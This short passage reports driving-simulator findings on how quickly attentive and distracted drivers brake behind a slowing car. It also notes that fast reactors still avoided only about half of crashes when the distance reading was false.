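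Even attentive drivers need time to judge a closing gap. In the simulator events with a two-second following distance and no warning, attentive drivers began braking an average of 2.32 seconds after the car ahead did, compared with 3.21 seconds for distracted drivers. Watching the road let drivers brake about 0.9 seconds sooner, but two of the ten attentive drivers still crashed.

Even drivers who react quickly need a usable cue. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the simulated drivers who reacted fastest still prevented only about half of the accidents when the distance reading was false.
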